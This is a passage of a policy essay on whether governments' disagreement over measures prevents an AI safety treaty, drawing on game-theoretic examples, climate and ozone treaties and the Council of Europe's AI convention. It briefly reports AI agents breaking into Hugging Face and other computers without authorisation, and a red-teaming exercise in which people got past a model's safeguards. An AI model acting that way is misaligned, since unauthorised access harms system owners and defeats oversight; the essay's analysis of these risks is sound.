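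Suppose joint tests raise B's confidence in X to 0.7. B then expects a net gain of 0.7 × 6 − 4 = 0.2 from X and can sign, although it still thinks Y is the better measure. It needs only to put X's chance of working above two-thirds. Governments that prefer different measures can therefore still reach a treaty, as long as there is one measure from which they all expect a net gain. If A also gave Y a 0.7 chance, both states would expect to gain from either treaty and would only have to settle which one to sign.

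Higher stakes also make disagreement less of an obstacle. If each adoption were worth 6 instead of 3, B would expect 0.8 from a treaty on X despite its original doubts. It would expect 3.8 if each state used its own preferred measure, so it would probably hold out for a treaty that let governments choose. People who think AI could be catastrophic therefore have less reason than others to wait for agreement on the best measure.

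Cheating is a separate problem. Even when B's confidence in X is 0.7, B expects 2.1 instead of 0.2 if A adopts X and B only pretends to. A would still sign if it thought B was at least 48% likely to comply, but B is less sure of the measure, so it would need to think A was about 90% likely to comply. A government with doubts about a measure therefore needs better verification than one without them.

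### How well the premises hold up

States can agree to a binding treaty without agreeing on specific measures. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) quotes one example, a convention on AI and human rights that the United States signed under President Biden. Its parties "shall adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures", and each decides what is appropriate. A party can therefore learn very little from the convention about what the others will do.

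A treaty has to specify something the other parties can check. This can be a result instead of a policy instrument. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, set national emissions limits that each government could meet in its own way. AI risk has no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, so negotiators would have to specify the measures themselves or use a proxy such as training compute. Agreement on measures is therefore closer to being a requirement for a treaty on AI than it was for one on carbon dioxide.

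The second premise also has exceptions. A government may join a treaty it thinks useless because staying out would be worse. If members refused to sell chips to outsiders, and B lost 2 as a result, B would sign the treaty on X and lose only 1.6. But such threats work on countries that need something from the members, and the United States and China would be the members making them.

Governments may care more about whether others will comply with a measure than about whether it works. The Center for American Progress reports that on 8 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause in AI development, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". His objection was about Chinese compliance, not about whether a pause would reduce the danger. If he meant what he said, a reliable way to check on Chinese developers might change his position, but better evidence about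 pauses would not.

The third premise is well supported for experts, but much less is known about whether it holds for governments. China's rules are closer to a licensing system than American rules are, and this difference could reflect different beliefs about what works or just different politics.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow. Governments could bind themselves to the few measures they agree on, such as reporting incidents, or to a procedure for choosing the rest. The policy researcher David Manheim gives roughly this reply.

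### What counts as equal effort

Suppose the United States offers to audit its developers, China offers to license them and Britain offers to tax them. Each can claim to be doing its share but cannot prove it to the others, and a government that suspects its partners of doing less will do less itself.

Climate negotiators disagreed over how to set each country's target even though they measured all emissions in tonnes. According to Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft's *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation*, many countries at first wanted everyone to cut emissions by the same percentage. Others objected, and negotiators considered at least ten more formulas before the chairman invited the industrialised countries to submit their own numbers. The EU had offered a 15% cut as part of a common commitment but settled for 8%. Russia promised no cut, and Australia and Iceland accepted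 limits that let their emissions grow by 8% and 10%.

Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft think the negotiators were right to seek a common commitment, but that it should have been a commitment to a price. Their reason is that people cooperate most reliably on the terms "I will if you will". A game in Cramton, MacKay and colleagues (2017), *Global Carbon Pricing*, illustrates the difference this makes. Ten selfish players have $10 each and pledge some of it to a common pot. A referee doubles the pot and divides it equally, so each player gets back 20 cents for every dollar he puts in.

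If the referee holds each player to his own pledge, everyone pledges nothing. But if he collects from each player only the lowest amount anyone pledged, pledging the full $10 is safe, because no one can contribute less than anyone else. At worst a player keeps his $10, and if everyone pledges $10, they all end up with $20.

The game depends on the players being alike. If one of them values each dollar in the original pot at only 8 cents, he gets back 80 cents' worth when all ten put in a dollar. He therefore pledges nothing, and under the referee's rule nobody else contributes either, which gives the least willing player a veto. Real negotiators would have to leave such a country out or pay it to join, and Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft propose a fund for poorer countries partly for this reason.

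Weitzman, in *Internalizing the Climate Externality*, explains why a common price might also change what governments ask for. A government that negotiates its own emissions limit wants a lenient one, because other countries suffer most of the harm from its emissions. A government that negotiates a common price has a reason to want it higher, because a higher price also reduces everyone else's emissions. Weitzman calls this a "countervailing force" against free riding. He adds that one price should be easier to negotiate than a separate limit for every country. A single world limit would not have the same advantage, because governments would still have to divide it up, and each would want a larger share.

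Countries can agree on a common carbon price without using the same policy to impose it. Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft propose calculating a country's average price by dividing its carbon revenue by its emissions. A country that raised $20 billion on 500 million tonnes would have a price of $40 a tonne, whether the money came from petrol taxes or permits. Two governments that disagreed about taxes and permits could then still compare their promises.

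Weitzman admits that there is "no airtight logic" for preferring a carbon price, and calls the claim that one number is easier to negotiate a plausible conjecture. His main evidence is the failure of Kyoto, which had other causes. Countries would still need penalties for cheating, probably tariffs. In his formal model, in *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?* (Weitzman, 2014), a majority vote weighted by population would set a price close to the efficient level only if the median person gained about as much from lower emissions as the average person. If a few people gained enormously and most gained little, the majority would vote for too low a price. When governments negotiated over something like a common price for shipping, the oil exporters opposed it.

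A tax on AI computing would give governments a single number to negotiate, but it would measure the amount of computing rather than the danger. A ceiling on the computing used in any one training run would also be a single number. Governments would not have to divide it among themselves, as they did with emissions limits at Kyoto, so Weitzman's main objection to quantities does not apply. A compulsory waiting period before developers use a new model has the same advantage. Each government would have some reason to want these rules to be strict, because they would also restrain its rivals.

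But a common rule of this kind would not guarantee equal effort. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would heavily restrict the leading country while not constraining a country whose developers never get near it.

### Who pays, and who is only pretending to doubt

Governments can agree that a measure works and still disagree about how to share its costs. In the example, suppose both states give X a 0.8 chance of working, but it costs A 3 and B 5. A then expects a net gain of 1.8 and B a net loss of 0.2. More research on X will not resolve this, but a payment from A to B of between 0.2 and 1.8 would leave both expecting to gain. If Y cost A 5 and B 3, each state would favour the measure that cost it less, and an observer might mistake this for a disagreement about what works.

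Different instruments for regulating AI would burden different countries. A ban on chips that can train models would hurt the countries that design and make those chips. Compulsory disclosure would require more of a company that keeps its models secret than of one that already publishes the weights, so it would probably burden American developers more than Chinese ones.

A government that objects to what it would give up under a measure also has a motive to say that the measure won't work, because doubting the evidence sounds better than admitting that it would rather win. Pretending to doubt the measure can also get the government a better offer. If B privately gives X a 0.7 chance but claims to give it only 0.45, A may offer B 1.3 or more to sign a treaty that B would have signed for nothing.

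Negotiators can test whether an objection to a measure is sincere, though not conclusively. They can offer the sceptic the measure it claims to prefer and see whether it finds a new objection. They can also check whether it already uses the disputed measure at home, or ask it to name in advance a test result that would change its mind. Bessent's objection to a pause is worth testing in this way. The US president has said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), so the United States might refuse a pause even if China offered one that inspectors could check.

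### When nobody knows how much is enough

In the examples so far, the states were unsure whether a measure would work. States may also be sure that a measure works but not know how much of it they need. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the effect of this second kind of uncertainty on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in 40 groups of ten.

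Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1. Every chip bought by anyone paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few, everyone lost a large sum. The students first proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding, and then chose what to buy. The groups played under four sets of conditions:

- The group needed 150 chips, and falling short cost each student €15.
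- The group needed 150 chips, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20.
- The loss was €15, but the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200.
- Both the loss and the number of chips were uncertain.

In the uncertain cases, a computerised spinning wheel settled the figures after everyone had paid.

Groups that knew how many chips they needed avoided the loss in 18 of 20 games. Not knowing the size of the loss made no significant difference. When the number of chips needed was uncertain, all 20 groups suffered the loss. These groups proposed higher targets, about 167 chips on average instead of about 150, but bought fewer than 80. When the target was known, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, about four in five bought fewer than they had pledged.

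The students' incentives explain the collapse. With a known target of 150, a student whose nine partners have bought 135 chips can prevent a €15 loss by spending €6 on the last 15. If the target might be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more expensive chip lowers the risk by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the student, plus the usual 5 cents, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so everyone would be better off if they all kept buying. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett says that when the threshold is known, nature itself enforces the agreement.

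A second experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), looked for the point at which cooperation fails. An expensive chip costs a student 95 cents after the 5 cents he gets back, so it pays for itself if it lowers the risk of losing €15 by at least 6.3 percentage points. This happens when the range of possible targets is no wider than

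15 / (1 − 0.05) = 15.8 chips.

The theory therefore predicts success when the target lies between 145 and 155, a range of 10, and failure when it lies between 140 and 160, a range of 20. The results were close to this prediction. With the narrower range, four of the ten groups bought enough to be certain of avoiding the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With the wider range, every group suffered the loss. The figures for a target of exactly 150 and for the range from 100 to 200 match those of the first experiment, so Barrett and Dannenberg probably reused the results from those 200 students.

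These experiments are a poor model of diplomacy in some ways. The students were equals who played for a few euros and had one round of announcements, while governments can talk for years and punish each other. Uncertainty may also still leave room for cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later article, notes that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

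For AI, the main lesson concerns how strict a measure should be. The students agreed on the instrument, because they all knew that only chips worked, but they still failed. Governments that agreed to cap training would face the same difficulty, because they don't know how much training is too much. The very low limit in MIRI's draft treaty is like telling the students to buy 200 chips. Such a limit may be best for all states together, but each would be tempted to train slightly larger models, since any one increase would add little to the risk.

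The finding about the size of the loss is more encouraging, because it suggests that governments may not need to agree on exactly how bad an AI catastrophe would be. However, all the students knew the range of possible losses and its average, and governments may not agree on either. A government that thinks the worst outcome is a brief computer security problem will do less to avoid it than one that expects human extinction.

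Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead of waiting for certainty. They point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose members restricted trade with non-members, and to technical standards for oil tankers, which became more worthwhile for each country as others adopted them. Better tests of AI models could also narrow the range of uncertainty, but the second experiment suggests that a small improvement may achieve nothing. Every group still suffered the loss when the range was 20 chips instead of 100.

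### When uncertainty helps

The political scientist Oran Young argued in 1989 that uncertainty can make agreement easier. If negotiators can't tell how a rule will affect their own country in the long run, they have a reason to choose one that would be acceptable whatever position their country ends up in. Young called this the "veil of uncertainty", a phrase he borrowed from Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan.

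Suppose two states are considering a rule that would leave whichever one leads in AI worse off by 4 points and the other better off by 6. A state that is 90% sure of leading expects to lose 3 points and rejects the rule. A state that thinks its chances are even expects to gain 1 point. Either state will accept the rule if it puts its own chance of leading below 60%.

Young's claim is compatible with Barrett and Dannenberg's results because it concerns a different kind of uncertainty. The students they tested were all in the same position and didn't know how much the group had to do, whereas Young's negotiators don't know which of them a rule will favour.

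Governments are probably not uncertain enough about who will lead in AI for the veil to help much at present. The United States knows that its companies lead. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Confidence on both sides could be worse for agreement than certainty about who will win. If both states think they have a 70% chance of leading, each expects to lose 1 from the rule and both reject it, although one of them must be wrong. The veil helps only if governments are modest about their prospects, or if the rule will last so long that they can predict little from today's lead.

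### Whether states can agree on what is safe

McBride and Thierer think governments would fail at an earlier stage, because they can't agree on what "safe" means. They cite research finding that people within most countries disagree about what a properly aligned model looks like, and they expect agreement to be even harder between countries with different values. By contrast, they say, governments negotiating over nuclear weapons had the clear goal of preventing the spread and unjustified use of those weapons.

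"Safety" can mean limiting what a model says or preventing an AI agent from causing harm, and a treaty should keep the two separate. China and the United States don't need a shared view of free speech to agree that an AI agent should not shut down a hospital. People disagree about what a model should say about religion or politics, and negotiators should not try to settle that in a treaty.

The contrast with nuclear weapons is partly sound. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that inspectors can draw a fairly clear line between a nuclear power station and a bomb, whereas a single AI model may do useful research and help someone kill people. That makes it hard to ban dangerous models without banning valuable ones, but it doesn't prevent countries from readily identifying which outcomes are dangerous.

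McBride and Thierer also have objections unrelated to definitions. They say openly that they expect authoritarian states to cheat, doubt that rivals would ever give inspectors enough access to AI systems, and believe the United States should not accept binding limits on an industry it leads. Someone who holds these views would oppose a treaty even if every government agreed on what "safe" means.

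Liu Chong, who directs a research centre at a Chinese think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, also doubts that governments can settle on a fixed definition of safety, but he still wants them to cooperate. He argues that AI changes too fast for any clear line between safe and dangerous, according to *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a September 2026 Korean news report by 최. He wants China and the United States to start from a common vocabulary and adjust their response as the risks change, rather than set abstract red lines. They would agree on how much independent action by an AI counts as dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. Neither country would have to share its technology or adopt the other's industrial policy.

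China-US Focus carries a similar proposal, for a joint committee that would keep updating a list of warning signs.

Liu is right that red lines based on computing power or test scores go out of date as algorithms improve, but he is less convincing about red lines based on conduct. In November 2024, President Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons, which Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, describes as a clear red line. It will mean much the same in 20 years, however capable AI becomes, because it restricts what people may hand over to a machine, not how capable the machine is. A ban on letting AI agents break into another country's computers would last as well, though compliance with either rule would be hard to check.

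Even under Liu's proposal, a government that agrees to a movable line still doesn't know what it will have to do in five years, so it will want a say in every revision. An agreed line would also lack the force that the known target had in the experiments. The students kept to 150 chips because falling short would cost them €15. If two governments only agree on a figure, nothing happens to the one that crosses it unless the other responds.

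The details of Liu's position reflect his own interests. He thinks American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks, since many of their best models are closed to outsiders. That may well be good for safety, but it would also give China more information about its competitors.

The two governments already face a smaller version of this problem, because they have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents and must decide what counts as serious. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would first need to make its own companies report incidents, and that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would probably trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. If the Australian government website that was breached had been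 Chinese, the breach would have called for a warning under Triolo's test but might not have under Chan's. The governments had not made the threshold public by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

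## Signing first and settling the measures later

The United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents before deciding what counts as serious. David Manheim thinks governments can begin an AI treaty in much the same way. His case has four premises:

1. Treaty negotiations start from a shared aim, and the parties work out the rules by bargaining.
2. The history of nuclear weapons treaties bears this out.
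3. Governments could share an aim for AI, which is that nobody builds superintelligence until people are sure it is safe.
4. International negotiations take years, and AI may not allow many.

He concludes that not knowing the rules is no reason to wait. He thinks the important questions are whether the risk is real and whether governments could verify and enforce an agreement, and he believes experts have answered yes to both. He is too optimistic about verification, since inspectors could count chips at declared sites but might never find a small secret project.

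Talks usually begin with an aim. Two countries that want more trade know that each will protect some of its industries, but they don't know which tariffs will remain. Each learns what the other will accept by making offers. It is therefore too early to say that China or the United States would never accept a limit on AI, since either might accept one in exchange for something else.

Manheim goes further and claims that governments can sign a treaty before they have final answers, because many treaties include a way to update their rules. Opening talks risks little more than diplomats' time, while accepting a binding duty means giving something up. The two states in the earlier example got stuck only because each had to commit to a measure it doubted. Someone can therefore believe that disagreement over measures blocks a binding treaty and still want governments to start talking now.

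The nuclear treaties are better evidence for opening talks early than for signing early. American, British and Soviet negotiators began discussing a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. They never agreed on how many inspections to allow for underground explosions, so they left those tests out of the treaty they signed in 1963. It banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which were easier to detect from a distance. Later arms treaties were more specific. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

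Of today's nuclear powers, only China and India have promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and India's policy has exceptions. Manheim is therefore wrong that nuclear powers have generally made this promise. States that all wanted to avoid nuclear war have disagreed for decades about even this apparently simple measure.

One reader of Manheim's essay objected that the technology is too uncertain for governments to know what they would be negotiating for. The reader expected most countries to stay away from talks about stopping AI development, but thought they might agree to something milder, such as warning each other about signs of misalignment. Manheim can reply that governments need to agree only on an aim, not the details. But his aim is already a measure, a ban of unknown length, and a government can't estimate what it would give up if nobody can say what would count as safe. Bessent's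 rejection of a pause also suggests that the American government doesn't share the aim.

### The ozone treaties

Manheim could have found better support in the treaties that protect the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would destroy the ozone layer. Governments disagreed about how to regulate CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban them in most sprays, while the European Community wanted to cap production capacity. Each side proposed roughly what it had already done at home.

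Unable to settle this, they signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985. It is a framework treaty, which sets an aim and a procedure and leaves the binding measures to later agreements, called protocols. Members promised to cooperate on research and exchange information but did not have to cut anything. A separate resolution called for more talks aimed at a protocol by 1987.

Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole.

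The protocol required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs and then halve it by 1999. Negotiators defined consumption as

production + imports − exports,

with each tonne weighted by its power to destroy ozone. A hundred tonnes of CFC-11, which has a weight of 1, counted as 100, and a hundred tonnes of CFC-115, with a weight of 0.6, counted as 60. Each government could choose how to meet its limit, so nobody had to win the argument between banning sprays and capping factories. The American government used tradable permits and later added a tax.

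The protocol also made staying out expensive. Members stopped importing the chemicals from non-members, then stopped importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators, and later stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members. As more countries joined, non-members had fewer suppliers and customers.

Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, but China and India did not join at first. In 1990 members agreed to set up a fund to pay the extra costs of switching, such as new factory equipment. Both countries joined within about two years.

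The Montreal Protocol's 1987 limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, but members could tighten them without a new treaty. If members can't reach a consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most developing members and most industrialised ones. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1990 members replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

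A treaty on AI would need such a procedure even more, because a fixed limit on training compute weakens as algorithms improve. But the United States and China seem unlikely to let a majority of other countries decide how large a model their companies may train. They might accept quick revisions if each kept a veto. Obvious mistakes would then be easy to correct, but either country could block a tighter limit it disliked.

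Substitutes did a lot to make the ozone limits acceptable. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives in about five years if there was a market for them. Limits on CFCs would create that market, and DuPont could expect to sell the replacements. The US Environmental Protection Agency also calculated that cutting CFCs would be worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did, mainly because it would prevent skin cancers. Free riding was therefore a much smaller problem than for most treaties.

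AI has no comparable substitute. Systems built for one job, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, could provide some of the benefits of a stronger general model, and the MIRI draft allows exemptions for such safe uses. But a company would be unlikely to earn as much from these narrow systems as from general models. There is also no way to measure the danger of training runs precisely enough to rate one as 0.6 times as dangerous as another.

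AI does resemble CFCs in two respects. A few firms make the dangerous product, and treaty members could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, though this would do little to get the United States or China to join.

### Two failures to agree on a method

In June 1946 the American representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activities. It could punish violators, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban atomic bombs, destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls afterwards.

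Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but neither would accept the order of steps the other proposed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. By the time of the 1963 test ban, the two countries had more than 30,000 nuclear warheads between them.

Manheim sees the Baruch Plan as a warning against trying to impose a complete solution before negotiations start. The episode supports settling the measures first at least as well, because the American and Soviet governments shared a stated aim but disagreed about the method, and took 17 years to agree on any limit to their own nuclear testing. If an AI race took a similar course, governments might not have that long to reach an agreement.

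Perhaps the two sides did not share the aim. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One blames the plan's failure on Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Another concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. On that account, the superpowers could agree to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1960s only because each could by then destroy the other, and both gained from keeping the weapons out of other hands. If Stalin was determined to have a bomb, a better sequence of inspections would not have changed his mind.

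The World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement is a more recent test. Governments decided to negotiate it in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and adopted it in May 2025. Members promise general improvements, such as stronger health systems and a global supply network for emergencies, but keep control of their own health policy. Manheim, who followed the talks closely, says the text contains essentially no real commitments because governments never agreed on what the treaty was supposed to achieve.

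Under the most contentious part of the agreement, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would share samples and genetic data, and in return participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, tests and medicines available to the WHO during a pandemic. Negotiators left the details to an annex. According to Health Policy Watch's *The pandemic agreement is adopted entry into force awaits an annex*, countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted that annex. They were supposed to finish it by May 2026, but PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, reports that the annual assembly gave them until its next meeting, or an earlier special session. If they need all that time, the agreement will open for signature more than five years after governments decided to negotiate it.

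Making signature depend on the annex prevents vaccine-producing countries from taking credit for a treaty and then losing interest in the part that requires them to give something up. The drawback is that a dispute over one exchange delays everything else. The ozone negotiators took the opposite risk when they signed the Vienna Convention without any limits, and they succeeded in agreeing on limits later.

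Manheim thinks AI is different because the people who want a treaty agree on what it should stop. Many campaigners do agree, but everyone at the WHO also wanted fewer and smaller pandemics. A shared aim helps negotiators only if it rules something out. Because "no unsafe superintelligence" does so, it is a better starting point than the WHO's aim, but fewer governments will accept it.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

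A framework treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024. It aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The text describes the convention as a framework that further instruments may supplement (Council of Europe, 2024).

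It has large exemptions:

- National defence is outside its scope.
- A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, though these should still respect international law.
- It does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- For companies that aren't acting on behalf of a public authority, each party can apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures".

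If the United States had ratified the convention before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the research exemption might have applied, because a private company was testing an unreleased model. Even if the exemption had not applied, the convention would have required the American government to address the risk but would not have specified how.

Hoxtell (2025) explains in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that the convention's text became so loose because negotiators wanted many signatories more than precise duties. The Biden administration said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, and Britain, Canada and Japan supported it. EU officials wanted the convention to cover companies by default, but they could give way because the AI Act would bind firms in Europe anyway.

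The two sides' positions were reversed on national security. American officials wanted to include it, partly because that would make it harder for countries that disrespect human rights, such as China, to join. The EU's negotiators had no mandate to include it, because member states had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act. Each exemption was therefore one that an important participant insisted on.

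The loose text has not brought quick ratification. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States and Britain. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May. It had not entered into force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from states that are. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump.

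The declarations accompanying the signatures show how much the parties' duties can differ. Norway will apply the convention's principles to private companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine promises only to take other appropriate measures, which it does not name.

If the convention enters into force, each party must report within two years on what it has done, and a conference of the parties can propose additions. But an amendment takes effect only if every party accepts it, so a single government could block a change that the ozone treaty's members could have made by a vote. Willing governments could still write a protocol that binds only themselves. It would do little about frontier AI without the United States, and China took no part in the negotiations.

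### Settling the terms of exit later

A government may hesitate to sign even a clear limit if it can't see how the limit would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this neglected problem. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have accepted a ceiling on training compute, much like the one in the MIRI draft, and considers what should lead them to raise it.

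Finke compares the exit terms of nine treaties on weapons and the environment, then judges seven ways to end or relax an AI agreement. The criteria, from most to least important, are how accurately a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, how well it preserves the signatories' sovereignty, how easy it is to verify and whether it has succeeded in an earlier treaty. These are one researcher's qualitative judgements. The survey covers the treaties' exit terms and what happened when states left, but it can't show which terms make treaties last.

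None of the nine treaties sets criteria for when its purpose has been achieved and it will end. They set time limits or let members withdraw. Under several arms treaties, a state may leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many members don't recognise that withdrawal. No state has left either of the ozone treaties.

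A good condition for lifting the limit depends on why governments wanted the limit. They may fear rogue AI, engineered pandemics, a shift in military power or mass unemployment. If researchers learned to control very capable systems, a government that feared rogue AI would want to lift the limit, but one that feared unemployment would not. Governments that shared Manheim's aim could therefore find out years later that they had meant different things by "safe".

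Even when the parties to a treaty agree on what would justify relaxing its limits, it is hard to test whether that condition has been met. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards. None found a method that worked on all ten forbidden requests. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Parties that had relied on the first result would have relaxed the limits too soon. Counting AI incidents is no more reliable, since someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose.

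Finke recommends reversing the order of the ozone treaties, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned. Governments would impose the ceiling immediately and spend the next five years setting up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. If they couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the ceiling for two years or let the agreement end. A member could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Four months is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up.

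An end date can make a limit much easier to sign. Suppose a state loses 2 units a year under a ceiling but gains 3 units a year in safety for the first five years, after which researchers know how to make stronger models safe. The state has a net gain of 5 if the ceiling ends then and a net loss of 35 if it lasts 25 years. A state that thinks these outcomes equally likely expects to lose 15 and will refuse, but it will sign if it can leave after five years. This answers part of the objection that governments wouldn't know what they were negotiating for.

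One weakness of the plan is that a government could gain by blocking the talks. If the agreement expired by default, a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition and wait, and its companies could collect chips in the meantime. If the ceiling continued by default, the most cautious government could keep it in place just as easily, and fewer states would sign. The plan also lets governments postpone only the terms of exit. They still have to agree on the ceiling and its level at the start.

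### When a framework leads to binding limits

The Vienna Convention led to binding limits because the United States, the largest national producer of CFCs, wanted them, and because the remaining dispute was about how to reduce something everyone could measure. The resolution on further talks also gave the negotiators a date to work towards. When the Council of Europe's convention was negotiated, the American government was unwilling to bind its companies and the EU had already bound its own, so neither had much reason to push for a stronger text.

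A framework can also end up replacing binding measures. Leaders who don't want to restrain their companies can point to their signature as proof that they have acted, and the public may lose interest. A framework can still lead to binding limits, as the 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol five years later, but Kyoto's limits left out much of the world.

Signing a framework can make binding AI rules more or less likely, depending on whether the leading states want them. Suppose governments have a 20% chance of agreeing on binding rules within five years without a framework. If the leading states want rules, a framework raises the chance to 35% because it gives them a forum and shared data. If they don't want rules, it lowers the chance to 10%. With these invented numbers, a framework helps only if the leading states are more than 40% likely to want rules.

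A framework is more promising if it sets a deadline for the first protocol, includes both the United States and China, and lets members tighten limits without everyone's consent. It should also collect evidence that would settle members' factual disputes, such as incident reports and results from common tests. Governments could agree to share this evidence while still disagreeing about licences and caps. This is the most persuasive version of Manheim's proposal because the first stage would be useful even if the second never happened.

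Signing first might still be too slow. If Burnham gets his compact at the G20 summit in November 2027, and negotiators then move as fast as they did between Vienna and Montreal, they will sign the first binding limits in the spring of 2030. Someone who expects dangerous superintelligence before then needs limits in the first treaty, so they can't put off the argument about which limits.

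## Rivalry, unequal stakes and what states have agreed

Governments could settle every argument about limits on AI and still not sign a treaty, because some may not want limits. Research can reduce doubt about whether a measure works, but it does little to persuade a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival or leave the burden to others. Anyone trying to end the deadlock needs to know whether doubt or unwillingness is the larger obstacle.

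### Rivalry between the United States and China

Strategic rivalry exists when a government cares about its lead over another state as well as its own welfare. Imagine a treaty that would make the United States better off by 2 units and China by 3. If American leaders count each unit of Chinese gain as a loss of 0.8 to themselves, they value the treaty at

2 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4

and refuse it. If the measure turned out to be twice as effective and both gains doubled, they would value the treaty at −0.8 and like it even less. A Chinese concession on trade worth 0.5 would help more. Each country would then gain 2.5, and if both weighed the other's gains in the same way, each would value the treaty at 0.5. But if each government counted the other's gain as an equal loss, no treaty could leave both of them satisfied.

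American officials talk as if the weight were high. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for super intelligence (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). The same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026).

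The rivalry has limits, though. The United States still licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to China, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It would be unlikely to do so if it treated every Chinese gain as an equal loss. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. His objection is therefore partly about money, and he might accept a cheap measure.

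*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that the politics and economics of AI make binding coordination nearly impossible for now. It says that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes.

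The American half of this argument is too strong, because no American law can stop a Chinese developer's agents from breaking into American computers, so the United States has something to gain from Chinese restraint. The Chinese half depends partly on how compliance is verified. If inspectors could count chips or computing operations without seeing the model weights, China would have less reason to refuse inspections, so better verification could help even between rivals.

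### Free riding between states

A free rider, unlike a rival, is happy for other countries to benefit from a treaty but hopes they will bear the cost. Free riding is a serious problem in climate policy, where other countries get most of the benefit when one country cuts its emissions. It is probably a smaller problem for the countries that lead in AI.

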